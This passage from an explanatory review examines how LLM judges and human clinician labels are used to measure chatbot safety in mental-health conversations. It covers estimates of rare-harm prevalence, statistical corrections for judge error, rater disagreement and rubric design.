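When both judges disagreed with the clinicians, the judges could sometimes have been right and the human labels wrong. But Sonnet and GPT-4o agreed with each other more closely than either did with the clinicians, so without human labels, their agreement would have made them look more accurate than they were.

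Shared errors also limit how much a jury can improve on its individual judges. The three psychosis judges had an average kappa of 0.66, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, almost the same as Gemini's 0.75. If their errors had been independent and the answers evenly divided between "yes" and "no", the majority vote would have reached about 0.85. Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges may have lowered the jury's kappa. Another likely reason the jury did no better than Gemini is that the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The jury still did better than a randomly chosen judge would on average, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

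VERA-MH's developers recommend pooling results from several judges. This can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that a panel of judges is not automatically reliable, and suggest considering how well judges agree when choosing its members. Without human labels, that approach could favour judges that miss the same problems. For the questions about regulated advice, it would probably exclude Haiku, the judge that most often objected to the responses.

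## Measurement in live products: estimating how often rare harm occurs

A judge that does well on a few hundred selected replies may still do badly on live traffic, where the category that matters can make up only one message in 10,000. Developers have begun to publish estimates of how often people in crisis use their chatbots and how often the chatbots respond badly. When cases are this rare, a tiny error in the detector can change an estimate severalfold.

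### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column of the table multiplies these shares by the 800 million weekly users reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025).

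| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

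All these figures describe what users wrote. Estimating how often ChatGPT gave a harmful reply also requires knowing what share of its replies to these users were harmful. OpenAI published only how much the share of unsatisfactory replies had changed.

Suppose 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in every million, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 90 percent recall and 99.9 percent specificity would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so its precision would be about 8 percent. It would flag 0.109 percent of messages, about 11 times the true share. OpenAI says in a footnote that it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it gives neither the recall nor the specificity of its system. It also does not say whether 0.01 percent is the share of messages flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. If it is the share flagged, specificity must be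 at least 99.99 percent, but most of the flags could still be false.

False alarms are more of a problem when counting users than when counting messages. Suppose a system counts a user as soon as it flags one of their messages. With 99.9 percent specificity, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 4.9 percent chance of being counted by mistake. To keep the share of users counted by mistake below 0.07 percent, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 14 harmless messages in a million.

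### Anthropic's estimates for Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. It rated the potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, as severe in 0.076 percent of conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

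With so many conversations, the sampling error is tiny. The model found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.045 to 0.052 percent. But that interval leaves out the classifier's mistakes. If the whole process wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for reality distortion, about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent rated severe would be false alarms.

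The validation was far too small to rule this out. One person labelled 50 conversations, with severe cases deliberately overrepresented. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the classifier had flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could have been as high as 7 percent. The screening step would lower the false-alarm rate of the whole process, but by an unknown amount. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test for a rare category, because a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe could pass it.

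The process can also miss cases. The screening step kept almost 90 percent of conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

Anthropic had earlier used a looser standard in a 2025 study of 4.46 million conversations, where it accepted automated labels once they agreed with human labels more than 80 percent of the time. A classifier could meet that standard while wrongly flagging almost a fifth of harmless conversations. That error rate may be acceptable for common topics, but it would make the classifier useless for a category as rare as severe harm.

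### Live traffic, hard cases and clinicians' ratings

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI also said that an updated version of GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour 65 to 80 percent less often. The company had three kinds of evidence for improvement. Each used its own sample, and one used a different older model for comparison.

| | Live traffic | Automated tests on hard cases | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases |
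|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, August version | GPT-4o |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% fewer failures | 27% to 92% compliant (89% fewer failures) | 39% fewer failures (677 rated) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% (61% fewer) | 52% fewer (630 rated) |
| Emotional reliance | 80% fewer | 50% to 97% (94% fewer) | 42% fewer (507 rated) |

The clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor, and on different conversations, from those used in the automated tests. The first row therefore doesn't show that clinicians saw less than half the improvement measured in the automated tests.

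Only live traffic can show how often something happens in real use. OpenAI reported a 65 percent reduction in failures but did not publish the rates, so the fall could have been from 20 percent of replies to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can also count failures only in conversations that its system detects. For suicide and self-harm, it introduced other safeguards during the same period as the new model, so the model may not account for all of the reduction.

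Automated tests can compare two models on the same difficult conversations before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the replies and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Such a test favours a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 20 percent of conversations, but not always the same ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0 percent and the new one could score 80 percent, although they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, since the August version scored 77 percent on suicide and self-harm. Some of the gain from 27 to 92 percent could still come from how the company chose the cases.

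The clinicians' ratings provide a check that does not depend on an automated grader, but their main weakness is disagreement. Pairs of clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

Disagreement can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. At 74 percent agreement, clinicians who share a standard but make random errors would each mislabel about 15 percent of replies. If the true share of undesirable replies fell by three-quarters, from 40 to 10 percent, the share they rated undesirable would fall by only about half, from 43 to 22 percent. If clinicians instead disagree about what a good reply is, the size of the reduction may depend on whose standard is used.

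The samples are also fairly small. If the 677 ratings were split evenly between the two models and 40 percent of GPT-4o's replies were undesirable, the 95 percent interval for the 39 percent reduction would run from about 23 to 51 percent. The differences between the clinicians' three results may therefore be due to chance.

### When the results point in opposite directions

Live measurements and hard-case tests can give opposite results on whether a model has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3 percent on hard mental health conversations, down from 94.4 percent for its predecessor, so its failure rate roughly doubled. In an A/B test, which gives different users different models at the same time, it did slightly better than its predecessor, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did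 slightly worse than its predecessor on hard tests of emotional reliance but better in live use, with high statistical confidence in the live result.

Both results could be correct. The hard conversations are usually very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so a new model could handle them worse while doing better in ordinary conversations. A team that wants to know about the worst cases should not dismiss the hard test just because the live result looks good.

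OpenAI warns that the live results have wide error bars. Suppose a model gives a bad reply to 5 messages in a million and its successor to 4. Even with a perfect judge, each model would need to answer about 36 million messages for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

Scores on hard cases are precise, but they can change when the test does. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7 percent on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October document and 68.8 percent in its November one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against directly comparing scores from different system cards because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. It also cautions that the company's hard tests for teenage users do not show how often failures occur in typical use.

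The size of a measured improvement depends on the test, even when one company compares the same two models. Anthropic measured how often two versions of Claude responded appropriately in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Reduction in failures (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Longer test conversations | 56% | 86% | 68% |
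| Continuing real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 91% | 86% |

Anthropic also runs a classifier on live conversations to decide when to show users a banner with crisis resources, but its account gives no figures for how often the banner appears.

OpenAI's newer results are harder to interpret. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent on internal tests. That could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. The update gives no new estimate of how common such conversations are.

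### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If researchers know a judge's recall and specificity, they can correct the share of replies it flags. The Rogan-Gladen formula reverses the earlier equation for the flagged share, *y*, to find the true prevalence, *x*:

*x* = (*y* + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

If a judge flags 5.85 percent of replies and has 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity, the estimated prevalence of harmful replies is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1 percent. The table shows how the estimate changes if the judge's real error rates are slightly different.

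| Recall | Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.5% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 94.0% | Below zero |
| 80% | 95.0% | 1.1% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity more than halves the estimate, while an error of 10 points in recall barely changes it. The problem is much worse at ChatGPT's scale. With a true prevalence of 0.01 percent, the estimate would fall below zero if specificity were 99.89 percent instead of the assumed 99.9 percent. To measure specificity to within 0.005 percentage points, people would have to label about 1.5 million harmless messages.

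Correcting the share of replies a judge flags can give a less accurate estimate of prevalence than ignoring the judge. If people label 1,000 random replies and 1 percent are severe, those labels alone give the prevalence to within about 0.6 percentage points. If researchers instead use the labels only to estimate the judge's specificity, then use that estimate to correct the flagged share of a huge sample, the margin of error is about 1.6 points.

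Recall matters more when the aim is to catch individual cases. Outsiders can test it by creating conversations that a system should flag. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers posed as teenagers and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If the alerts were inactive, the tests show a gap in protection for new accounts but do not measure the detector's recall.

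### Constrained maximum likelihood

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a small set of replies labelled by both people and a judge with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. They estimate the prevalence, the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) together by finding the three values that make all the observed labels most likely.

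Error rates estimated from few human labels can be far off, so the method restricts them to a plausible range calculated from those labels. If the judge caught 9 of 10 severe replies, for example, the method would keep its estimated recall between about 71 and 94 percent. These are 75 percent intervals, so each will miss the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random error.

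Without the restriction, the estimate becomes unbiased as the samples grow, but judge labels add little when harm is rare. However many replies the judge labels, its labels can reduce the variance of an estimate based on human labels alone by at most a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge labels. For the judge with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity, ρ² is 0.72 when half the replies are severe but 0.13 when 1 percent are. At 1 percent prevalence, unlimited labels from this judge would be worth only about 150 more human labels on top of 1,000. A judge with 50 percent recall and 99.9 percent specificity would be more useful at that prevalence, with a ρ² of 0.41.

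If researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, the gain would be far larger. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels, the variance at 1 percent prevalence would be about 14 times smaller than with human labels alone. The restriction is meant to achieve part of that gain.

If researchers fix the judge's error rates at wrong values, the estimate of how often harm occurs stays biased however much data they collect, even as more judge labels make it more precise. At 1 percent prevalence, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in recall. Shen and colleagues prove these results for error rates fixed at a single value, but not for the method they recommend, which takes a range of error rates from human labels and then uses the same labels for the estimate.

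The method worked better than its competitors in the paper's experiments. On unsafe replies from the language model Alpaca-7B, it reduced the mean squared error by around 9 percent, which makes the typical error about 5 percent smaller. A version that estimated the judge's error rates separately at different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by more than 30 percent when human labels were scarce.

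### Hypothesis tests with noisy judges

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the rate of harm is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that starts by assuming the model is unsafe and certifies it only if the judge flags few enough replies. If the limit is 2 percent, a judge with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity would flag 6.7 percent of replies from a model exactly at the limit. The test sets its cut-off below 6.7 percent to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

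If the human-labelled set contains 10 severe and 990 other replies, and the judge labels 100,000 more, the test certifies a model only if the judge flags less than about 5.5 percent of its replies. The judge would flag 5.85 percent of replies from a model with a true severe rate of 1 percent, so the test would not certify it. An ordinary test on the 1,000 human labels alone would certify the same model. More judge labels would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-alarm rate.

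Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when using the judge beats using human labels alone. In this example, a judge with 90 percent recall would need a specificity of about 99.55 percent to meet it. The method is more useful when failures are common, and their main illustration has a limit of 25 percent. They found that prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that use judge labels without modelling the judge's error rates, usually detected safe models more often than their own test did. They still prefer their test because it shows how good the judge is and whether it is worth using.

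The test is meant to guarantee that an unsafe model will pass no more than 5 percent of the time, or whatever error rate the developer chooses. The paper describes this as a guarantee for finite samples, but the proof adds an error term that shrinks only as the numbers of judge labels, human-labelled failures and human-labelled successes all grow. With 10 severe replies, that term may not be small. If the judge happened to catch all 10, the formula would set its recall at exactly 100 percent, with no allowance for uncertainty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare. They also warn that choosing a judge on the same human labels used for the test can invalidate the guarantee.

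### When the human labels are contested

Both methods treat the human label as the truth. If human labels are wrong, the methods still estimate how often people would apply them, and adding judge labels cannot correct the error. The rater described earlier catches 90 percent of severe replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. When the true prevalence is 1 percent, this rater calls 2.88 percent of replies severe, and an unconstrained estimate would settle on that figure. The model would then usually fail a test with a 2 percent limit, even though its true rate is half the limit. If raters instead missed half of all severe replies and made no other mistakes, the estimate would settle on 0.5 percent, and a model with a true rate of 1 percent could pass a test with a 0.75 percent limit.

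When clinicians apply different standards, the measured prevalence also depends on how their labels are combined. Suppose all clinicians agree that 0.5 percent of replies are severe, and 40 percent of clinicians also consider a further 2 percent severe. The prevalence is then 0.5 percent by the majority vote of a large panel, 1.3 percent if one randomly chosen clinician labels each reply, and 2.5 percent if one panel member's objection is enough to count a reply as severe. With a limit of 1 percent, the same model passes under the majority rule and fails under the other two. The statistical guarantee can hold for any of these definitions, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

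As with the three psychiatrists' ICC, the intervals are also too narrow if only a few people provided the labels, because the calculation leaves out the chance that another panel would have applied a different standard.

Rater mistakes cause particular trouble when researchers measure a judge's error rates on an enriched sample and apply them to live traffic. Suppose half the replies in a validation sample are severe and the same fallible rater labels them. The judge then appears wrong whenever it flags a severe reply that the rater missed. If their errors are independent, a judge with a true specificity of 95 percent would have a measured specificity of about 87 percent. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then turn a live flag rate of 5.85 percent into a negative prevalence, although the true prevalence is 1 percent.

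Feng and colleagues caution that their certificates carry over any bias in the human labels, and suggest that future methods treat the true label as unknown. Such a method could use several ratings of each reply to estimate how often raters make mistakes, but it could not resolve differences in their standards.

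## Labelling experiments: how the question is asked and the answers combined

Human labels depend partly on the form of the question. A rater who thinks a reply could reasonably be called either harmful or harmless usually has to pick one label, so the researchers never learn about the doubt. They lose more information when they merge several raters' answers into one reference label.

### Raters who find both answers reasonable

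*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking raters a question. A forced-choice question requires exactly one answer, while a response-set question lets the rater tick every answer they consider reasonable.

A forced-choice question can make a judge look much harsher than clinicians even when they would give the same mix of answers to a response-set question, which lets raters tick every answer they find reasonable. For example, if 100 clinicians are asked whether a reply is harmful, 30 might tick only "yes", 30 only "no" and 40 both. On a forced-choice question, those 40 must pick one answer. If they all pick "no", 30 percent of the clinicians' answers are "yes". Over repeated runs, a judge could give the same mix of response-set answers but pick "yes" whenever it would tick both, and 70 percent of its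 forced-choice answers would then be "yes".

In general, if a share *f* of the undecided raters choose "yes", the share of "yes" answers is 30 percent + *f* × 40 percent. Guerdan and colleagues' full model also allows for slips. Forced-choice answers alone are not enough to work out how many raters were undecided. A result of 30 percent "yes" could come from these clinicians, if all the undecided ones chose "no", or from 30 who are sure the reply is harmful and 70 who are sure it is not.

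Forced choice can also rank two judges in the wrong order. Suppose clinicians consider 30 of 100 replies clearly harmful, 30 clearly harmless and 40 open to either label. Forced to choose, they label the open ones harmless. Judge A classifies every reply as they do but, when forced to choose, labels the open ones harmful, so it matches only 60 of their labels. Judge B classifies the 40 open replies as clearly harmless and matches all 100. A developer who wants to block anything that could reasonably be called harmful would be better off with Judge A, which would identify all 70 such replies if it could give both labels, while Judge B would let 40 of them through.

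### The cost of choosing a judge the usual way

Guerdan and colleagues tested this problem on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They used five commercial language models as judges. The human raters had answered only forced-choice questions, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". (In the example with 100 clinicians, the equivalent share is 40 of 70, or 57 percent.)

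The usual method is to choose the judge whose labels most often match the human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was chosen this way under every assumption about how many raters found both answers reasonable, and it was the right choice if none did. If at least 30 percent of the raters who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small matched people's allow-or-block decisions better. At 30 percent, choosing Claude instead made those decisions 34.5 percent less consistent with people's.

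The 34.5 percent figure is therefore conditional. Guerdan and colleagues cite the judges' own answers as evidence that 30 percent is plausible. The equivalent share was 32 percent for Claude and 44 percent for Mistral Small, the two judges closest to the human labels, but only 4 to 11 percent for the other three. This is weak support, because the paper's main point is that judges and people may handle doubtful cases differently.

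The assumption also affects estimates of how common toxicity is. When a comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, raising the assumed share from zero to 5 percent doubled the estimated prevalence. But a 5 percent share only lowers the proportion of "toxic" votes a comment needs from 50 to about 47 percent. The estimate can double only if as many comments lie at or just below the halfway mark as above it, so estimates from other datasets could be much less sensitive to the assumption.

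*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the paper, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine models. The largest loss is now 31 percent. In the new main example, which is in the code repository, the best judge is OpenAI's o3-mini, but the forced-choice method ranks it only fourth.

These losses are worst cases. In a draft that covered 11 tasks with eight models, the same judge ranked best on kappa and on the error in estimated prevalence for one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But for the fluency of news summaries, selecting a judge by one measure that compares whole distributions of forced-choice answers led to one whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by a further 28 percentage points.

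Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or telling raters how to resolve doubtful cases. Where that isn't possible, they recommend response sets, in which raters tick every reasonable answer. This may take raters longer, especially when there are many options. Researchers who already have forced-choice labels can ask both kinds of question about roughly 100 items and use the answers to estimate how raters resolve their doubts. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

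Response sets show when a rater is unsure, but they don't resolve disagreements between raters who are each sure. For example, the psychiatrist who insisted on an explicit disclaimer might have ticked only one score.

### Majority votes, adjudication, averages and full distributions

The table shows three replies that ten clinicians have each labelled as no harm (0), minor harm (1) or severe harm (2).

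| | Ten say minor | Five say none, five say severe | Six say none, four say severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Minor harm | No label | No harm |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One expert settles disputes | Minor harm | Depends on the expert | Depends on the expert |
| Full distribution | 0%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 0%, 50% | 60%, 0%, 40% |

A majority vote discards how many raters disagreed with the majority. Four of the ten clinicians think the third reply is severely harmful, but it gets the same label as a reply that all ten consider harmless.

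An average reflects the minority's votes but hides how the votes were distributed. The first two replies have the same average score, although the clinicians agree completely on the first and are split between the extremes on the second. A developer might want to tolerate the first and have someone investigate the second.

Adjudication, in which an expert or a discussion settles disputes, can correct slips and bring in knowledge the raters lacked. It also replaces the panel's range of standards with the adjudicator's, and if researchers publish only the settled labels, readers can't tell which ones were disputed.

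In *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated symptom ratings from recorded psychiatric interviews, a senior clinician re-rated cases where the AI and human scores differed widely, without seeing either score. The AI's ratings differed from the senior clinician's by 22 points in total, and the original human ratings by 26. This suggests that AI errors did not cause every discrepancy, but the gap is small and depends on one clinician's ratings. The re-rating also can't reveal mistakes in cases where the AI and human scores were close.

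The full distribution shows what share of raters chose each label, and researchers can compare it with the judge's answers over repeated runs or with the probabilities the judge gives to each label. But a 60–40 split doesn't show whether the clinicians made slips or applied different standards, or whether the same clinicians are in the minority each time. To find out, researchers need to keep each rater's individual answers, with a code for who gave them. They can still calculate a majority or an average from these later, but they can't recover the individual answers from a majority label.

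### DICES and differences between groups

A full distribution is only informative with many raters per item. An early large example is DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations with safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released in 2023. In one part, 123 people in the United States, of various genders, ages and ethnic groups, rated each of 350 conversations. In the other, 990 conversations each have about 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. Few safety datasets have so many ratings per conversation, though the chatbots are long out of date, so the ratings don't show how safe current models are.

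With this many raters, researchers can see when a majority vote hides a group's opinion, which they would miss with three raters per reply. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group in which 80 percent consider a reply unsafe, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. Overall, 40 percent call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe".

Even 123 raters allow only a rough comparison between groups on a single conversation. If the raters divide into two groups of about 60 and opinion is evenly split within each, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 18 percentage points. Researchers can detect smaller differences by pooling conversations, but the same 123 people rated all 350. Adding conversations would measure those people's opinions more precisely without making them more representative of their groups.

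Some researchers have modelled the disagreement instead of removing it. In 2022, before DICES, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a classifier to predict each rater's label instead of only the majority's. Guerdan and colleagues' later model separates opinions from slips and from the way raters resolve doubt, but it assumes that slips and ways of resolving doubt don't depend on who the rater is. If one group of raters tends to choose "unsafe" when in doubt and another tends to choose "safe", the model could count that habit as a difference of opinion. Collecting response sets from both groups would help to distinguish the habit from a difference of opinion.

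### Scoring agreed and contested items separately

One overall score can hide a large difference between two judges. Suppose raters agree on 80 percent of replies and disagree on the rest, and researchers score each judge against one of the raters.

| | Match on agreed replies | Match on contested replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Judge B | 87.5% | 75% | 85% |

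Judge B gets one in eight of the agreed replies wrong, and Judge A one in 20. Judge B makes up the difference by matching this particular rater more often on contested replies, an advantage it might lose against another rater. The agreed replies are the better test of competence, because results on the contested ones show whose standard the judge tends to follow.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* had two people label 100 model responses on four questions, such as whether the model kept its original claim after a user challenged it. For three of the questions, the judge matched the two people on 84 to 96 percent of the responses where they agreed. These figures are more informative than the overall agreement of 82.2 percent between the judge and one annotator, because a mismatch with two people who agree is more likely to be the judge's mistake than a mismatch with one person. However,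 each of the three figures is based on only 70 to 89 responses.

The exception was the question about the original claim, which had four possible labels: "maintained", "modified", "abandoned" and "replaced". The judge matched only 44.9 percent of the agreed labels. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, one for keeping the claim and one for dropping it, the figure rose to 85.2 percent. They conclude that the judge has trouble distinguishing degrees of revision but can usually tell whether a model dropped its claim.

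That explanation is probably incomplete, because the judge matched 70.9 percent of the main annotator's labels on the same question across the full sample of 320, and responses on which two people agree should be easier to judge. The two people agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, and the judge matched 31 of those 69. Even if it also matched the main annotator on all 31 disputed responses, it would have matched only 62 of the 100, so it must have matched at least 165 of the other 220, or 75 percent. The 100 responses may have contained an unusual mix of cases, or one of the figures may be wrong.

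### Noise among the agreed items

Two unsure raters can give an item the same label by chance, so not every item they agree on is a clear case. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, estimate how often this happens. Their model divides items into easy ones, which everyone labels the same way, and hard ones, where each rater in effect tosses a coin.

Suppose two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often. Kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would accept. If the raters label hard items as if by tossing a coin, they match on about half of them, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the 900 agreed items are also hard. Allowing for chance variation, this model gives an upper limit of 13.8 percent noise among the agreed items, with 95 percent confidence.

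| Raters | Items all raters agree on (of 1,000) | Kappa | Upper limit on noise among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.80 | 13.8% |
| 2 | 967 | 0.93 | 5% |
| 3 | 850 | about 0.80 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 660 | about 0.64 | 5% |

The five raters have the lowest kappa, but the items on which they all agree include as small a share of hard items as those from two raters with a kappa of 0.93. Five raters guessing at random between two labels would all match only 6 percent of the time, so requiring all five to agree excludes most hard items.

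The noise matters when researchers compare judges. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that, by luck alone, two equally good systems could differ by up to 35 correct answers (3.9 percentage points) on the 900 agreed items. This cautious bound holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers (1.8 points).

The problem is worse when the label is rare. Suppose each rater calls a contested reply severe only 10 percent of the time. Two raters then agree on 82 percent of contested replies, nearly always on "not severe". For every 100 disagreements researchers see, they should expect about 456 more contested replies among the agreements, about 450 of which both raters labelled "not severe". A third rater helps less than in the balanced case, because all three would still agree on 73 percent of contested replies. A set of agreed "safe" replies can therefore contain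 many that a sizeable minority of clinicians would call dangerous.

The coin-toss model is a simplification. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman support it with a study of metaphors in which people withdrew some of their own labels when shown the items again four to eight weeks later. But clinicians with firm and opposite standards don't label at random, and when raters share a mistake, their agreement means the item counts as easy under the model. The upper limits don't account for shared mistakes.

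Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing systems only on items that raters agree on and publishing the estimated noise. This is sensible for comparing systems on a settled question. But a safety test that dropped every contested item would lose many of the most important cases, since the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on most other topics. Reporting contested items separately avoids this loss.

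### Rubrics built on observable acts

Raters should disagree less when asked whether a chatbot did something specific, such as asking about suicidal thoughts, than when asked to rate its empathy. The clinicians who used VERA-MH, the suicide safety test, agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did, but the two studies differed in many ways besides their rubrics.

| | Psychiatrist panel | VERA-MH validation |
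|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | ICC 0.269 | Alpha 0.77 |
| Rating task | Eight qualities on a five-point scale | Five dimensions, with a category for each |
| Material | 360 replies, most with high scores | 90 conversations, many with serious omissions |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Six clinicians from one company |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Joint training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |

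Any of these differences could have raised agreement, especially the regular feedback and the wider range of quality in the VERA-MH conversations. The two statistics are also not directly comparable.

A somewhat closer comparison is between VERA-MH and its own earlier version. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians gave matching ratings 48 percent of the time on whether the chatbot detected risk, and 36 percent on whether it took appropriate action. The judge at that stage was much too lenient. It rated 88 percent of behaviour as best practice, compared with 46 percent for clinicians, and never used the most serious rating, which clinicians gave 7 percent of the time.

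The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them in a flow. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits these changes with helping the judge and clinicians reach agreement of at least 0.77. The clinicians' own raw agreement in the later validation was 83 percent, so the improvement does not come only from switching from percentages to alpha. But the developers did not compare the two rubrics using the same clinicians and conversations, so better training or clearer conversations could explain some of the improvement.

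Studies that keep the raters the same provide better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues' clearer definitions raised agreement among the same three people, although practice could explain some of the gain. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the four raters answered several questions about the same days of simulated chatbot use. Alpha was 0.76 for how far the chatbot had recognised the user's delusions, 0.62 for education, 0.57 for recommendations and 0.49 for interpretation. The raters and the material were identical, so the differences must come from the questions or from how much the chatbots varied on each one.

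The same study shows that researchers can sometimes get a more reliable measure from the ratings they already have. The raters often disagreed on the score for a single day but agreed well on when a chatbot's behaviour changed. The ICC was 0.84 for the day the chatbot first described the user's experience in clinical terms, and the typical spread between raters was three days. For a study of how quickly chatbots recognise a delusion, that date may be more useful than the daily scores.

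The best test of a rubric would be to randomly assign clinicians to rate the same replies using either broad or specific instructions. Higher agreement among those given specific instructions would not show that the acts listed in them captured what the researchers wanted to measure.

### What TherapyGym gained and lost by dropping two skills

Researchers can also raise agreement by removing the questions that raters disagree about. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing and training chatbots in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Two licensed practitioners rated simulated sessions from 0 to 6 on 11 skills from a scale that supervisors use for human therapists. The researchers dropped the two skills with the lowest agreement, then trained a chatbot with a reward that combined a judge's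 scores on the other nine with penalties for unsafe behaviour.

| Skill | Alpha | Rank correlation | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Applying CBT techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | No |

Dropping the two skills raised the average alpha only from 0.50 to 0.54, but it removed much of what makes the therapy distinctive. In guided discovery, the therapist uses questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. A chatbot could now earn a high reward by setting an agenda, asking for feedback and assigning homework, even if it told clients what to think.

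The case for dropping guided discovery is also weak by the researchers' own standard, which was that raters should put sessions in the same order, even if their scores differed. Raters agreed more on the order for guided discovery than for understanding or interpersonal effectiveness, both of which the researchers kept. The low alpha for guided discovery could mean that one practitioner was consistently stricter.

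Which skills pass the cut-off is also uncertain, because both practitioners rated only 20 percent of the sessions, or about 23 of the 116. The 95 percent interval for the rank correlation on CBT techniques therefore runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.67. A different 23 sessions could easily have led the researchers to keep that skill and drop interpersonal effectiveness.

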